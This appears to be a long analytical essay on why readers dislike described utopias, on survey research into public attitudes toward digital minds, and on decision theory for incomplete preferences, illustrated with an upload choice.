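The highest-scoring utopia emphasized freedom. People in it could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else's life. The government-centred one Karnofsky had written "performed horribly". He hadn't expected this, because the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left.

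The result fits the idea that readers distrust designers, since a free society doesn't need anyone to plan other people's days. Karnofsky met the same distrust at the Society for Utopian Studies conference, where people often seemed to use "utopian" to describe someone naive enough to think they know how the world should be. One person there associated utopia with totalitarianism.

But in the winning description, everyone could also afford whatever they wanted, had strong friendships and felt happy. A version that left out the wealth, happiness and fulfilment still came third, so freedom seems to have some appeal of its own. The reason is less clear. Some respondents may want a varied society, while others may just like a description that lets them fill in the details themselves.

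To test for distrust of planners, a researcher could describe the same daily life to two groups and change only its history. One group would read that a planning board designed the community's customs, and the other that people developed them over two centuries and were always free to leave. If the second group liked the community much more, distrust of planners would explain much of the first group's dislike.

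### Happiness as relief

George Orwell described the same puzzle in a Christmas essay for the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, which he signed John Freeman (1943). He thought everyone would like to abolish the evils that H. G. Wells abolished in his novels about the future, such as war, dirt, hunger and overwork, but he doubted that anyone wanted to live in the result. He thought people could describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only by contrast. He found the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens convincing because for once the family has enough to eat. Similarly, poor and overworked people pictured heaven as a place of endless rest with streets of gold.

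A life without hunger may be dull to read about and still be well worth having. Orwell compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache, but the comparison shows less than he suggests. Someone whose teeth have been fine for years would still refuse a toothache, even though they get little pleasure from having healthy teeth and couldn't write an exciting book about it.

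People who describe their own utopias seem to imagine relief from present problems. One contributor to Scientific American's *What's Your Utopia?* wanted an end to environmental alarm, politics without personal gain, cheaper colleges, and a friendship with Robert Redford. Another wanted to keep some conflict, because debates are entertaining and competition can give life meaning.

### A week at Chautauqua

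The psychologist and philosopher William James had stayed somewhere like a utopia, rather than just reading a description of one. In an 1899 book, he recalled visiting the Assembly Grounds on Chautauqua Lake in upstate New York, where thousands of people gathered for lectures and entertainment. They had a college, a choir of seven hundred, every kind of sport, and no poverty, crime or police. He went for a day and stayed for a week, spellbound, but when he left he caught himself saying, "Ouf! What a relief!"

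James decided that Chautauqua lacked danger and struggle. He was reacting to the place itself, not to a description that left too much out, so his dislike is some evidence that people really do want challenge. But he stayed much longer than he had planned, and reports disliking it only after he left. He also changed his mind about what he had been missing. On the train to Buffalo, he saw a workman on the edge of a tall iron structure and realized that he had been looking at life as a "remote spectator", longing for heroism and overlooking it in ordinary labour.

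So James partly wanted a struggle to watch. This is a preference about the world, but it differs from wanting to struggle oneself, and a labourer with an aching back might have preferred Chautauqua to Buffalo. Readers of utopian novels are also spectators, and they may be bored by a society that would suit them well as residents.

### Too little to go on

An author can describe a good future in everyday terms or stress how far it would surpass anything people know. Everyday descriptions give readers something definite to object to, and may also be too modest. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Deep Utopia*, has imagined great apes discussing whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas as an advantage. A loftier description avoids that mistake but gives readers little to want. Orwell noticed that preachers can terrify a congregation with the details of hell but fall back on words like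 "bliss" when they reach heaven. Someone told only that a future will be better than they can understand may agree that it would be better without having compared it with anything.

Karnofsky finds a similar trade-off in utopias that emphasize choice. His example is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in which people can leave any community they dislike and start their own. Such a world doesn't sound oppressive, but it is hard to picture and so isn't very compelling.

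If a reader dislikes a society because they know too little about it, harmless extra detail should make them like it more. *Walden Two* is a poor test of this, because the details that put Karnofsky off were customs he had reason to dislike, and he was quoting Wikipedia's summary of the novel. An ordinary life also sounds bleak when summarized as eight hours at a desk, two on a train and seven asleep, even if the person living it is happy. But more detail won't make everyone agree. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommends a short story of about twelve pages that makes heavy use of digital people, and expects it to sound like a utopia to some readers and a dystopia to others.

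### A future that should shock us

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks we should expect to dislike a good future at first. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Modern life would amaze, disgust and frighten Franklin, though he would probably agree that life had improved. Yudkowsky thinks a better future would shock us in the same way, and that utopias fail partly because their authors try to make them comforting. He adds that most shocking changes are for the worse, so we can't infer from people's shock that a world is good. If he is right, a reader's first reaction is weak evidence either way.

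Yudkowsky tried inventing a better world in which he would feel out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he put it in. For example, people there don't discuss science in public because it would spoil it for others, like giving away the ending of a film. He had always loved the idea of science as public knowledge, yet he came to find this world more attractive than anything he had seriously proposed, and began to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea.

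He may already have cared more about finding things out for himself than he had realized. Or perhaps he formed the preference by spending so long on the story, in which case it might fade, as the students' enthusiasm for their chosen jobs did. Yudkowsky suspected that picturing a better future in too much detail is emotionally unwise.

### Losing a very good future

If readers had no opinion of their own about a society, its author should be able to make it attractive or repellent by changing the tone. *Brave New World* is weak evidence for this. Its society has peace, wealth and advanced technology, and many of its citizens call it wonderful, but it also has features that people could reasonably hate, such as a state that engineers and raises every child. A better test would change the tone and keep the facts fixed.

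Researchers have measured what happens when people learn that a future would be very good. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a comparison devised by Derek Parfit. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who focus on the number of deaths should choose the first difference, while people who care more about humanity losing its future should choose the second, which would make extinction uniquely bad.

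One group of participants read only the basic descriptions. A second group also read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it died out. A third group read that humanity would live for a very long time, unless everyone was killed, in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime, depression or sadness. The table shows how many in each group judged extinction uniquely bad.

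| Sample | Basic description | Reminder of the long term | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American adults | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not asked | 77% |

Most study participants thought that losing a future without sadness, along with the last fifth of humanity, was worse than the deaths of the other four-fifths. They seem to have regarded that future as worth having, even though it sounds like the kind of utopia that readers find dull. But the alternative was a world with no people, so we can't conclude that they would prefer this future to the present. They also didn't have to judge whether the future was good, because the researchers had told them it was.

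The wording may also have contributed to the increase. Unlike the basic version, the text about the very good future guaranteed that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe and mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

Schubert and colleagues also tested people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 24 out of 28 judged extinction uniquely bad without reading a description of the future, and 35 out of 37 did so after reading one. They presumably already had a long and good future in mind. The other samples' answers depended much more on what they had just read. These participants may have had no settled view, or they may have had one about good futures but applied it only when prompted to think about the future.

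A prompt can also change one answer without changing a related one. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about the deaths of everyone in a city of a million. Yet this second group did not prioritize preventing extinction over issues such as healthcare and education detectably more than the first group did. Starting figures had a similarly limited effect in one of the noise experiments.

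### Small changes and four doors

Karnofsky suggests making utopia easier to imagine by starting from the present and removing only things that are clearly bad. His first example is today's world without cancer. At the opposite extreme is a world where everyone feels constant pleasure and nothing else about present life remains. He thinks many people would call this a dystopia. Between these, he imagines a world where nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people compete to make ambitious art and games. One "song" consists of living fifty years of a fictional person's life, ending with a divorce and a tune in a bar. This world still has careers, rivalry and jealousy. When he reduces the jealousy and suffering, it sounds a little duller and more alien to him.

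That last comparison gives some support to the idea that people want challenge, though it rests on only one man's reaction. The world without cancer supports it less, because it avoids all the problems at once: it keeps challenge and variety, it doesn't need a designer, and readers can fill in the rest from their own lives. Their approval shows that they can evaluate a small change, but not that they could evaluate a world where nearly everything was different.

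Karnofsky also imagines a waiting room with four doors, leading to the world without such evils, the world of pleasure, and the two worlds of art and games. People choose a door and arrange in advance how they will reconsider, for example by returning after ten years. They can also add worlds of their own design. He finds this fairly satisfying, although he wouldn't say that of any of the four worlds.

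The doors reduce the problem of sameness, and they also reduce distrust if people believe they can really leave. But someone who can't rank the four worlds has an especially good reason to want the waiting room, because it lets them put off the decision. So liking the waiting room doesn't show that they prefer any of the worlds behind the doors.

His other suggestion is that people should reach a better world gradually. Many things about modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who lived through all 300 years might feel fine about them. The physicist David Deutsch, in Scientific American's *Visions of a Better World*, similarly rejects utopianism and thinks progress comes only through piecemeal improvements. Unlike a description, gradual change would let people experience each step and give them a chance to turn back. It would also change the people judging the result.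 If they approved, they might have learned that their earlier fears were mistaken, or they might only have got used to it. One way to check would be to ask them at each step whether they would still choose it over the world they started in, while they remembered that world well enough to compare.

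## Public attitudes toward digital minds

Karnofsky expects readers to disagree about whether a society full of digital people sounds like a utopia. One reason may be that some readers doubt digital people would feel anything. A digital mind is a computer system that has, or appears to have, mental states such as feelings. It could be an uploaded human or an AI system not copied from a brain. People's attitudes to living alongside digital minds depend on how they answer at least four questions: whether such minds could feel, whether harming them would be wrong, whether they should have rights, and whether anyone should create them.

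A person's views on whether to create digital minds, whether to protect them, and whether to be uploaded may not predict one another. Someone who loves dogs may want breeders to stop producing pugs because many pugs struggle to breathe. Similarly, someone could support a ban on digital minds out of concern for what would happen to them, and someone who would refuse to be uploaded might still want uploads to have legal protection. Of these questions, only the one about creating digital minds comes close to measuring how people rank a world with such minds against a world without them.

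### The AIMS survey

Since 2021 the Sentience Institute, an American research organization, has asked US adults about digital minds in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Sentience is the capacity to have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Ipsos and other survey companies recruit the respondents, who match the US population in age, sex, region, race, education and income. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat 2026) reports that people saw more signs of mind in AI in 2023 than in 2021 and expressed more moral concern for it. The institute ran the survey again in 2025.

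Support for banning the development of sentient AI also rose, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 66% support in a sample of 1,099 people in late 2024. So Americans became more concerned about how people treat AI and more opposed to creating AI that can feel, much as someone who loves dogs might oppose breeding pugs. But Americans also came to see AI as more of a threat between 2021 and 2023, which could explain the growing support for a ban even if concern for AI's welfare played no part.

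In the 2024 AIMS sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, 45% believed it didn't, and 38% weren't sure. Other ways of asking get very different results. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites a survey in which 67% of 300 US residents thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had subjective experience. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would be among that 67%, but could reasonably answer "no" or "not sure" in AIMS.

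### Who takes the survey

The Sentience Institute also put the 2024 questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. The institute chose Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, yet the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Only 57% of the Prolific sample supported banning sentient AI, and 11% thought it already existed. The Prolific participants also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat.

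The Prolific sample was more educated and more liberal than the Ipsos sample, and 64% had held a conversation with an AI, compared with 29%. But differences in age, politics, experience with AI and similar characteristics explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. Familiarity with AI should have made the Prolific sample more concerned, not less, since people who read and watch more about AI tend to express more concern for it. Researchers therefore can't make a Prolific sample match the public just by adjusting for these characteristics.

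This matters because many experiments on digital minds use Prolific. An experimenter who randomly gives participants different descriptions can still tell whether the descriptions changed their answers, but the effect might be larger or smaller among the general public.

### Researchers and the public

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 825 US adults from Prolific and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from a single point of view. The invitation to researchers revealed only that the topic was related to AI, so an interest in AI consciousness can't have determined who replied. However, only 6% of the researchers who received the invitation took part.

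The median member of the public thought there was a 5% chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, a 30% chance that one would exist by 2034, and a 60% chance by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%. Other respondents named the year by which such a system would be 90% likely, and the public's median answer was 2075. That is surprisingly early, since the people who answered in percentages put the chance at only 60% by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never". The two methods gave much closer answers for when such a system would become more likely than not.

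Most people in both groups thought AI systems with subjective experience should have responsibilities, such as being honest and accountable for their actions. Far fewer thought they should have civil and political rights, such as citizenship and the right to vote. People were also much less willing to protect the welfare of such systems than the welfare of animals. Respondents seem to distinguish between these questions instead of giving general approval or disapproval.

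Forty-one percent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, while 31% disagreed. But only 31% supported a government ban, and 41% opposed one. These attitudes are compatible, just as someone can think people shouldn't lie to their friends without wanting a law against it.

The low support for a government ban is harder to reconcile with AIMS, in which 57% of the Prolific sample supported one. AIMS excludes people with no opinion from its percentages, whereas 28% of the public sample in Dreksler's survey took neither side, but even without them, only 43% supported a ban. AIMS asked about "sentience" and Dreksler's survey about "subjective experience", and the questions that came before also differed. Those differences shouldn't have much effect on people with a firm view about whether such minds should exist.

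### Four exchanges with a chatbot

In an online experiment, researchers tested whether a short conversation could change people's views. They asked 400 Americans from Prolific to imagine digital humans, exact computer simulations of people's bodies and brains. They told participants that both digital humans and chimpanzees could feel exactly as much suffering and pleasure as biological humans. Participants then rated how capable of suffering each was, compared with a typical human, and how bad it would be to harm one.

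Next, participants had four exchanges with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It argued to some, chosen at random, that harming a digital human would be as wrong as harming a biological one, and made the same case for chimpanzees to the others. Participants then saw their original ratings and could change them. The table shows how ratings of each being changed among the participants who had discussed it.

| Average rating out of 100 | Before | After |
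|---|---|---|
| Badness of harming a digital human | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Digital humans' capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Badness of harming a chimpanzee | 83.9 | 87.6 |
| Chimpanzees' capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 |

Ratings of harm for digital humans and chimpanzees both moved a little over a fifth of the way from where they started to 100. By that measure, people were about equally persuadable on the two subjects. The ratings for chimpanzees rose by fewer points, but they were already high and had little room to rise, as the researchers acknowledge. The smaller increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people have much more settled views about chimpanzees.

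The researchers also warn that participants may have changed their answers to please them. They tried to allow for this by comparing the two groups, but participants who had just heard a chatbot defend digital humans could guess which rating it was supposed to raise. The researchers planned to question the same people again about a month later. Such changes could last, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports durable effects from short conversations.

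### An assistant called Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 Prolific users, who read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and searches for information. Depending on the experiment, the descriptions varied Corion's sentience, its autonomy, or both. The sentient Corion was described as having moods and enjoying a cool breeze, and the autonomous one as able to turn itself on and choose its own goals.

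In the experiment that varied only sentience, people who read that Corion was sentient rated its capacity to feel at 69 out of 100, compared with 6 among those who read that it felt nothing. But their agreement that considerations of fairness apply to AIs was only about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale. This is weak evidence that a large change in belief hardly affects people's values, because the first rating was about Corion and the second was about AIs in general. Reading about one sentient assistant gives people no reason to worry about fairness to other systems, such as satnavs.

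Describing Corion as sentient increased support for banning advanced AI in one experiment, reduced it in the next, and made no detectable difference in the last and largest. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's release, or explicitly separating sentience from autonomy, might have changed how people reacted. Average support could also hardly move if many people changed their minds in opposite directions. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotion in a chatbot's dialogue did more than apparent knowledge to make it seem conscious, but the same feature made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less.

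Participants also filled in details about Corion that the researchers had left out. People told only that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than people told only that it wasn't. In the experiment that mentioned only autonomy, people rated the autonomous Corion's sentience about 30 points higher than the non-autonomous one's. These effects were much smaller when the description covered both traits. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) also found that people attributed more emotional capacity to future AIs than to current ones.

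When an interviewer asks about "sentient AI", many people probably imagine AI that also makes its own decisions. Autonomy consistently made AI seem more harmful in these experiments. A person might therefore oppose sentient AI because they expect it to be uncontrollable, and feel differently about a digital mind that could enjoy things but couldn't act without permission.

### Rejecting the premise

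Participants in the chatbot experiment should have rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at 100 if they accepted what the researchers had told them. Their average rating before the conversation was 53.7. Ratings varied more than if everyone had picked a random number between 0 and 100. This suggests that many people accepted the premise and many others almost completely rejected it, rather than that most people thought digital humans would feel about half as much.

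Any reluctance to choose the ends of the scale can explain only a small part of the shortfall for digital humans, because people rated chimpanzees' capacity to suffer at 87.3 after reading the same claim about chimpanzees.

The question was meant to measure how bad people think it would be to harm a digital human who suffers as we do. Respondents who think computers can't suffer may have rejected that premise and instead rated how bad it would be to damage a program that behaves like a person.

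In any survey about a hypothetical world, respondents may doubt what they are told to assume. Some students refused Nozick's experience machine because they doubted it would work, although the story said it did. The problem seems worse for digital minds, because an engineer could demonstrate a working experience machine to a sceptic, but it's hard to see what would convince the same sceptic that a digital human was in pain.

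An interviewer also can't solve the problem just by telling people to assume that digital humans feel. Someone convinced that only living brains can feel may regard suffering programs as impossible and have no idea how to evaluate a world full of them. If they give a number anyway, it may reflect their doubts about the scenario more than any ranking of the world it describes.

### Changed beliefs or changed values

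The chatbot may have raised the harm ratings by convincing people that digital humans could suffer, or by convincing them that this suffering would matter more than they had thought. To see why one rating can't separate these, let *p* be the probability a person assigns to digital humans being able to feel. Let *v* be how bad the person thinks harming one would be if it could feel, as a fraction of how bad it is to harm a biological human. If harming an unfeeling program doesn't matter at all, we might expect a rating of

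100 × *p* × *v*.

Someone who is certain that digital humans can feel, but gives harm to them half weight, would answer 50. So would someone who has no bias against digital minds and gives harm to them full weight, but thinks there is a 50% chance that they can feel.

We can make a rough estimate by treating the average rating of capacity to suffer as *p*. This puts *v* at about 0.83 before the conversation and about 0.89 afterwards. If *v* had stayed the same, the change in belief would still have raised the harm rating by about 8 of the 12.5 points. The researchers' regression gives a lower figure. People whose suffering ratings were ten points higher tended to rate harm 6.5 points higher, which would account for about half of the increase.

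The researchers also analysed directly how much changed beliefs about sentience contributed to the increase in harm ratings. They attribute 5.92 points to these beliefs for chimpanzees and 0.60 points for digital humans. The figure for chimpanzees is odd, since their rating rose by only 3.7 points. The two figures may have been accidentally switched. If so, changed beliefs again explain about half of the increase for digital humans.

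These estimates assume that people first decided how much digital humans could suffer and then how bad it would be to harm them. Some may have done the reverse, raising their suffering rating to justify a new opinion about harm. Others may have used a threshold instead of multiplying. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration, the public's median answer was 67%. A person with such a threshold could go from no concern to considerable concern after a small change in belief, with no change in values.

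There is stronger evidence that some people would value digital minds less than humans even if they believed those minds could feel. *Substratism*, which reports five studies by Ali Ladak and colleagues with 2,129 participants, finds that people show little moral concern for AIs even when researchers describe them as indistinguishable from humans. The title refers to moral bias against AIs because they are made of silicon instead of flesh. According to a summary by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted by O'Toole (2026) in *Word*, participants imagined exact digital copies of humans, with the same capacity for pain, and favoured protecting one biological human over about 1,000 digital ones when they had to choose.

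Doubt about sentience can't easily explain the choice to protect one human over 1,000 digital copies. If there were even a 1% chance that the copies could feel, and their pain mattered as much as a human's, protecting 1,000 of them would be worth as much on average as protecting ten biological humans. So people who choose the one human must be almost certain that the copies feel nothing, value them far less, or not be multiplying the chance of sentience by the number of copies. The last is quite possible, since people offered only a little more to clean up all of Ontario's polluted lakes than to clean up some of them. Participants may also have thought that someone could replace a lost copy by making another.

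A simple way to separate belief from value would be to look only at people who rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at 100. If those people also rated the badness of harming one at close to 100, the low average would mostly reflect disbelief. If they rated it much lower, they would be discounting suffering they accepted was real. The data from the chatbot experiment are public, so others could check this.

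### Answers with nothing behind them

Some people may answer survey questions about digital minds without having a view on them. As a rough baseline, a third of George Bishop's respondents took a side on a law he had invented. In AIMS, 62% of the 2024 sample said yes or no when asked whether sentient AI already existed. If a third of people would take a side on almost anything, up to about half of those answers might not reflect a real view. That estimate is probably too high, because AIMS let people say they weren't sure, which makes it easier to admit to having no opinion.

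In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". He studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, their answers matched about as poorly over two years as over four, whereas gradual changes of opinion should have made the four-year match worse. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and that most of the others were answering more or less at random. Critics replied that vague questions can make people with real opinions seem inconsistent.

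National percentages can't show whether people have non-attitudes, because the total stays the same if as many people switch from yes to no as from no to yes. Support for banning sentient AI has risen steadily, but many of the individual answers could still be guesses. Dreksler and colleagues warn that their respondents' answers may be unstable, because many had probably thought little about AI and subjective experience before.

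Still, people don't answer questions about digital minds entirely at random. The more they think digital humans can suffer, the worse they tend to think it would be to harm them. We would expect this from people who already believe that suffering matters in humans and animals, since they can apply that belief to a new kind of being without having thought about it before. But the belief gives them a basis for judging how to treat a digital mind that exists, not whether a world with such minds would be better than one without them.

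Researchers could test for non-attitudes by adding questions about an imaginary type of AI to the survey and asking the same people all the questions again a few months later. If people's answers about digital minds changed as often as their answers about the imaginary AI, most of them probably had no settled view of either.

It would also help to ask people to compare two worlds that are equally safe and pleasant for biological humans, one of which also contains a billion happy digital people. In Dreksler's survey, 59% of the public thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. Many people who want to ban such systems may therefore be trying to avoid the danger. We can't tell from their support for a ban whether they would welcome the safe world with digital people, dislike it, or have no view.

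## Modelling missing preferences with partial orderings and sets of utilities

Someone with no view about a world of digital people can still have firm preferences about other worlds. Standard economic theory has no place for such a person, because it assumes that everyone can rank any two options. Economists call this assumption completeness. If X ≿ Y means that a person likes X at least as much as Y, completeness requires that for any X and Y,

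X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.

A person who weakly prefers each of two options to the other is indifferent between them. If they weakly prefer neither to the other, they have what Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) calls a preferential gap.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed the modern theory of expected utility in the 1940s, conceded that people may not always be able to decide which of two options they prefer. The mathematician Robert Aumann went further in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), developing a theory that drops completeness, the assumption that people can rank any two options. He thought completeness was a poor description of people and "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", as quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), meaning that he doubted rational people must be able to rank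 everything.

In one of his examples, someone chooses between a cup of cocoa and a gamble that yields either coffee or tea. They prefer the cocoa if the gamble will probably yield coffee, and the gamble if it will probably yield tea. In between, there may be a range of probabilities over which they can't rank the two, rather than an exact probability at which they are indifferent.

### A set of utility functions

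A person's ranking can be consistent even if it leaves some pairs of options unranked. Suppose someone prefers one flat to another only if it is cheaper and no farther from work, or closer and no more expensive. They can't rank a cheap, distant flat against an expensive one next door to the office. But if they prefer the first of three flats to the second and the second to the third, they also prefer the first to the third. Economists call a ranking like this a partial ordering.

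Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed how to represent such a ranking with numbers, even when the options are lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. A person with complete preferences needs only one utility function. Dubra and colleagues use a set of them, *U*, and count a person as liking lottery *p* at least as much as lottery *q* exactly when every function in the set agrees:

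*p* ≿ *q* if and only if E*ₚ*(*u*) ≥ E*_q*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*,

where E*ₚ*(*u*) is the expected utility of *p* on the function *u*.

Such a set exists if the person's preferences are transitive, independent and continuous, and the space of possible outcomes is compact, as any finite set is. Independence means that if someone likes *p* at least as much as *q*, they still do when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery. Continuity means that if someone likes each lottery in one series at least as much as its counterpart in another, they also like the lottery that the first series approaches at least as much as the one that the second approaches. Leonetti, in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, gives conditions that work for any outcomes we could number one after another, and shows that they don't carry over to larger collections.

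Aumann had looked for a single utility function that respects every preference a person has. But a single function always ranks two options or values them equally, so it hides where a preference is missing. As noted in an early draft of the 2004 article, signed Manolo Sr. (2002), we can't recover the person's preferences from Aumann's function. A set of utility functions does let us recover them.

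### An ordinary life and an upload

Consider someone who is torn about whether they would survive being uploaded. We can describe them with two utility functions:

| Outcome | If an upload counts as survival | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ordinary life | 80 | 80 |
| Slightly better ordinary life | 81 | 81 |
| Upload | 1,000 | 0 |

They prefer the better ordinary life to the plain one, because it scores higher on both functions. They can't rank the upload against either ordinary life, because the upload scores higher than both on the first function and lower than both on the second.

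Improving the ordinary life from 80 to 81 doesn't create a preference, since both numbers lie between 0 and 1,000, and this is the pattern behind the small-improvement argument. The ordinary life would have to be worth 1,000 before the person preferred it to the upload. Improving the uploaded life helps even less. It might then be worth 2,000 on the first function, but it would still be worth 0 on the second, which assumes the person doesn't survive to enjoy it.

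The person can still rank some gambles that involve uploading. Suppose they can have the better ordinary life with a 1% risk of being uploaded instead. The expected utilities are 90.19 and 80.19, both above 80, so they prefer this gamble to the plain ordinary life. With a 2% risk, the expected utilities are 99.38 and 79.38, and because only one is above 80, they can't rank the gamble against the plain ordinary life. The highest risk they would definitely accept is 1 in 81.

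We can't settle the choice by averaging the two functions, because the functions in a set don't come with probabilities and their scales are arbitrary. Their averages are 500 for the upload and 80 for the plain life. But we can divide the first function by 100 without changing which lotteries score higher on it. The upload is then worth 10 on that function and the plain life 0.8, so the plain life has the higher average, 40.4 to 5. Averaging the original functions would be right for someone who thought there was an even chance of surviving, but that person has no gap in their preferences. They would choose uploading whenever they put the chance of surviving above 8%.

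### Trading down

People with preferential gaps may end up with something worse than they could have had, like Broome's student, who turned down a safe passage and then took a dangerous one. Suppose somebody offers our person the upload in exchange for the better ordinary life, and then the plain ordinary life in exchange for the upload. Our person has no preference against either trade, but accepting both lowers their utility from 81 to 80 on both functions.

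Philosophers call this a money pump because the person could lose money in a similar way. Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a repeating version in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. The person would pay a little to move from the plain life back to the better one, which they definitely prefer, and the trades could then start again.

Gustafsson notes that the offers aren't certain to work, because a person with a gap might refuse the second trade and keep the upload, whereas someone whose preferences run in a circle prefers each trade to refusing it. Gustafsson still thinks the example counts against gaps. In his view, people with rational preferences and beliefs can't make an irrational series of choices unless at least one of the choices is irrational. So if neither trade is irrational, the preferences must be irrational. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in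 *There are no coherence theorems* that such conclusions aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false.

The objection applies to missing preferences between any options that people could swap. It therefore still stands even though these particular trades may be impossible, because nobody may ever be able to return to an ordinary life after being uploaded.

### Remembering what one turned down

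A person can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the better ordinary life, they would refuse the plain one and remain an upload.

Sami Petersen's 2023 article *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a rule of this kind. The person considers whole plans instead of single trades, and never follows a plan if they prefer another that was available earlier. Petersen proves that someone who follows this rule never ends up with something worse than they could have had. He was interested in AI systems that would willingly shut down. Thornley had proposed designing such systems by giving them preferential gaps.

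The rule makes a person's choices depend on their past. Suppose two uploads with the same preferences are each offered a return to a plain ordinary life. The one who gave up the better ordinary life has to refuse, while the one who never had it may accept. This seems odd if all that matters is how their lives go from now on. The rule also requires people to remember what they have turned down. And an observer who saw only the refusal might wrongly infer that the first upload prefers being uploaded.

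If a person makes enough refusals like this, they might end up behaving as if they had ranked everything. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it was equally free to set off towards the water. This seems right when all the options are known from the start. When unforeseen options turn up, Petersen finds that earlier choices can fill in some gaps, but never all.

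A simpler rule is to trade only for something one definitely prefers. Our person would then refuse the upload and keep the better life. But if they started with the plain life and could reach the better one only by first accepting the upload, they would refuse that step and miss a guaranteed improvement. They would also tend to keep whatever they had, so their behaviour would be hard to tell from status quo bias.

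Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, agrees that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, but he thinks the relationship between what people prefer and what they may rationally choose is subtler than theorists usually assume. That complication seems acceptable. To avoid the money pump, people with incomplete preferences need to plan ahead or keep track of their choices, but they don't need to rank everything.

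### Two sealed boxes

In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare identifies a problem that arises even when there is only one choice to make. He considers someone who can't rank two items, and still can't when either one is slightly improved. In Doody's version, from *Hard Choices Made Harder*, the items are vouchers for a skiing holiday and a beach holiday. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which of two sealed boxes, and someone then adds $20 to the larger box. Must a rational person take the larger box?

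It seems so, because both boxes offer the same chances of the same holidays, and only one includes $20. But the person also knows that however the coin landed, they wouldn't prefer what is in the larger box. They don't prefer skiing with $20 to the beach, or the beach with $20 to skiing.

A set of utility functions gives a definite answer. Suppose the first box contains the better ordinary life if the coin landed heads and the upload if it landed tails. The second contains the upload on heads and the plain ordinary life on tails. The first box has an expected utility of 540.5 or 40.5, depending on the utility function, and the second has 540 or 40. So the person must prefer the first box, even though they can't rank the contents of the two boxes however the coin landed.

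Doody shows that anyone with gaps of this kind has to give up at least one of four principles:

- If two options offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, a person should be indifferent between them.
- If one option turns out better than another whatever happens, a person should prefer it.
- Someone who prefers X to Y, and is indifferent between Y and Z, should prefer X to Z.
- Nobody has to prefer an option that can't turn out better than the alternative.

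Representing people by a set of utilities means giving up the last principle. Hare cautiously accepts this, and Ralf Bader defends a similar view in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). Bales and colleagues would keep the last principle and let people take either box. They also object that the case for the sweetened box depends on exactly even odds. If our coin lands heads 51% of the time, the first box has expected utilities of about 531 and 41, and the second about 549 and 39, so the person can't rank them.

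Hare's side can reply that the two boxes no longer offer the same chances, so the original argument for taking the first one doesn't apply. It still seems strange that such a slight bias in the coin would remove a requirement of rationality.

### Better than either prize

Sets of utilities have another surprising consequence. Suppose our person could also live a long, healthy life in their present body after losing all their memories and character. This might be worth 0 on the function that counts an upload as survival, because the memories are gone, and 200 on the other, because the body lives on. They can't rank this life against either the upload or the ordinary life, which is worth 80 on both functions.

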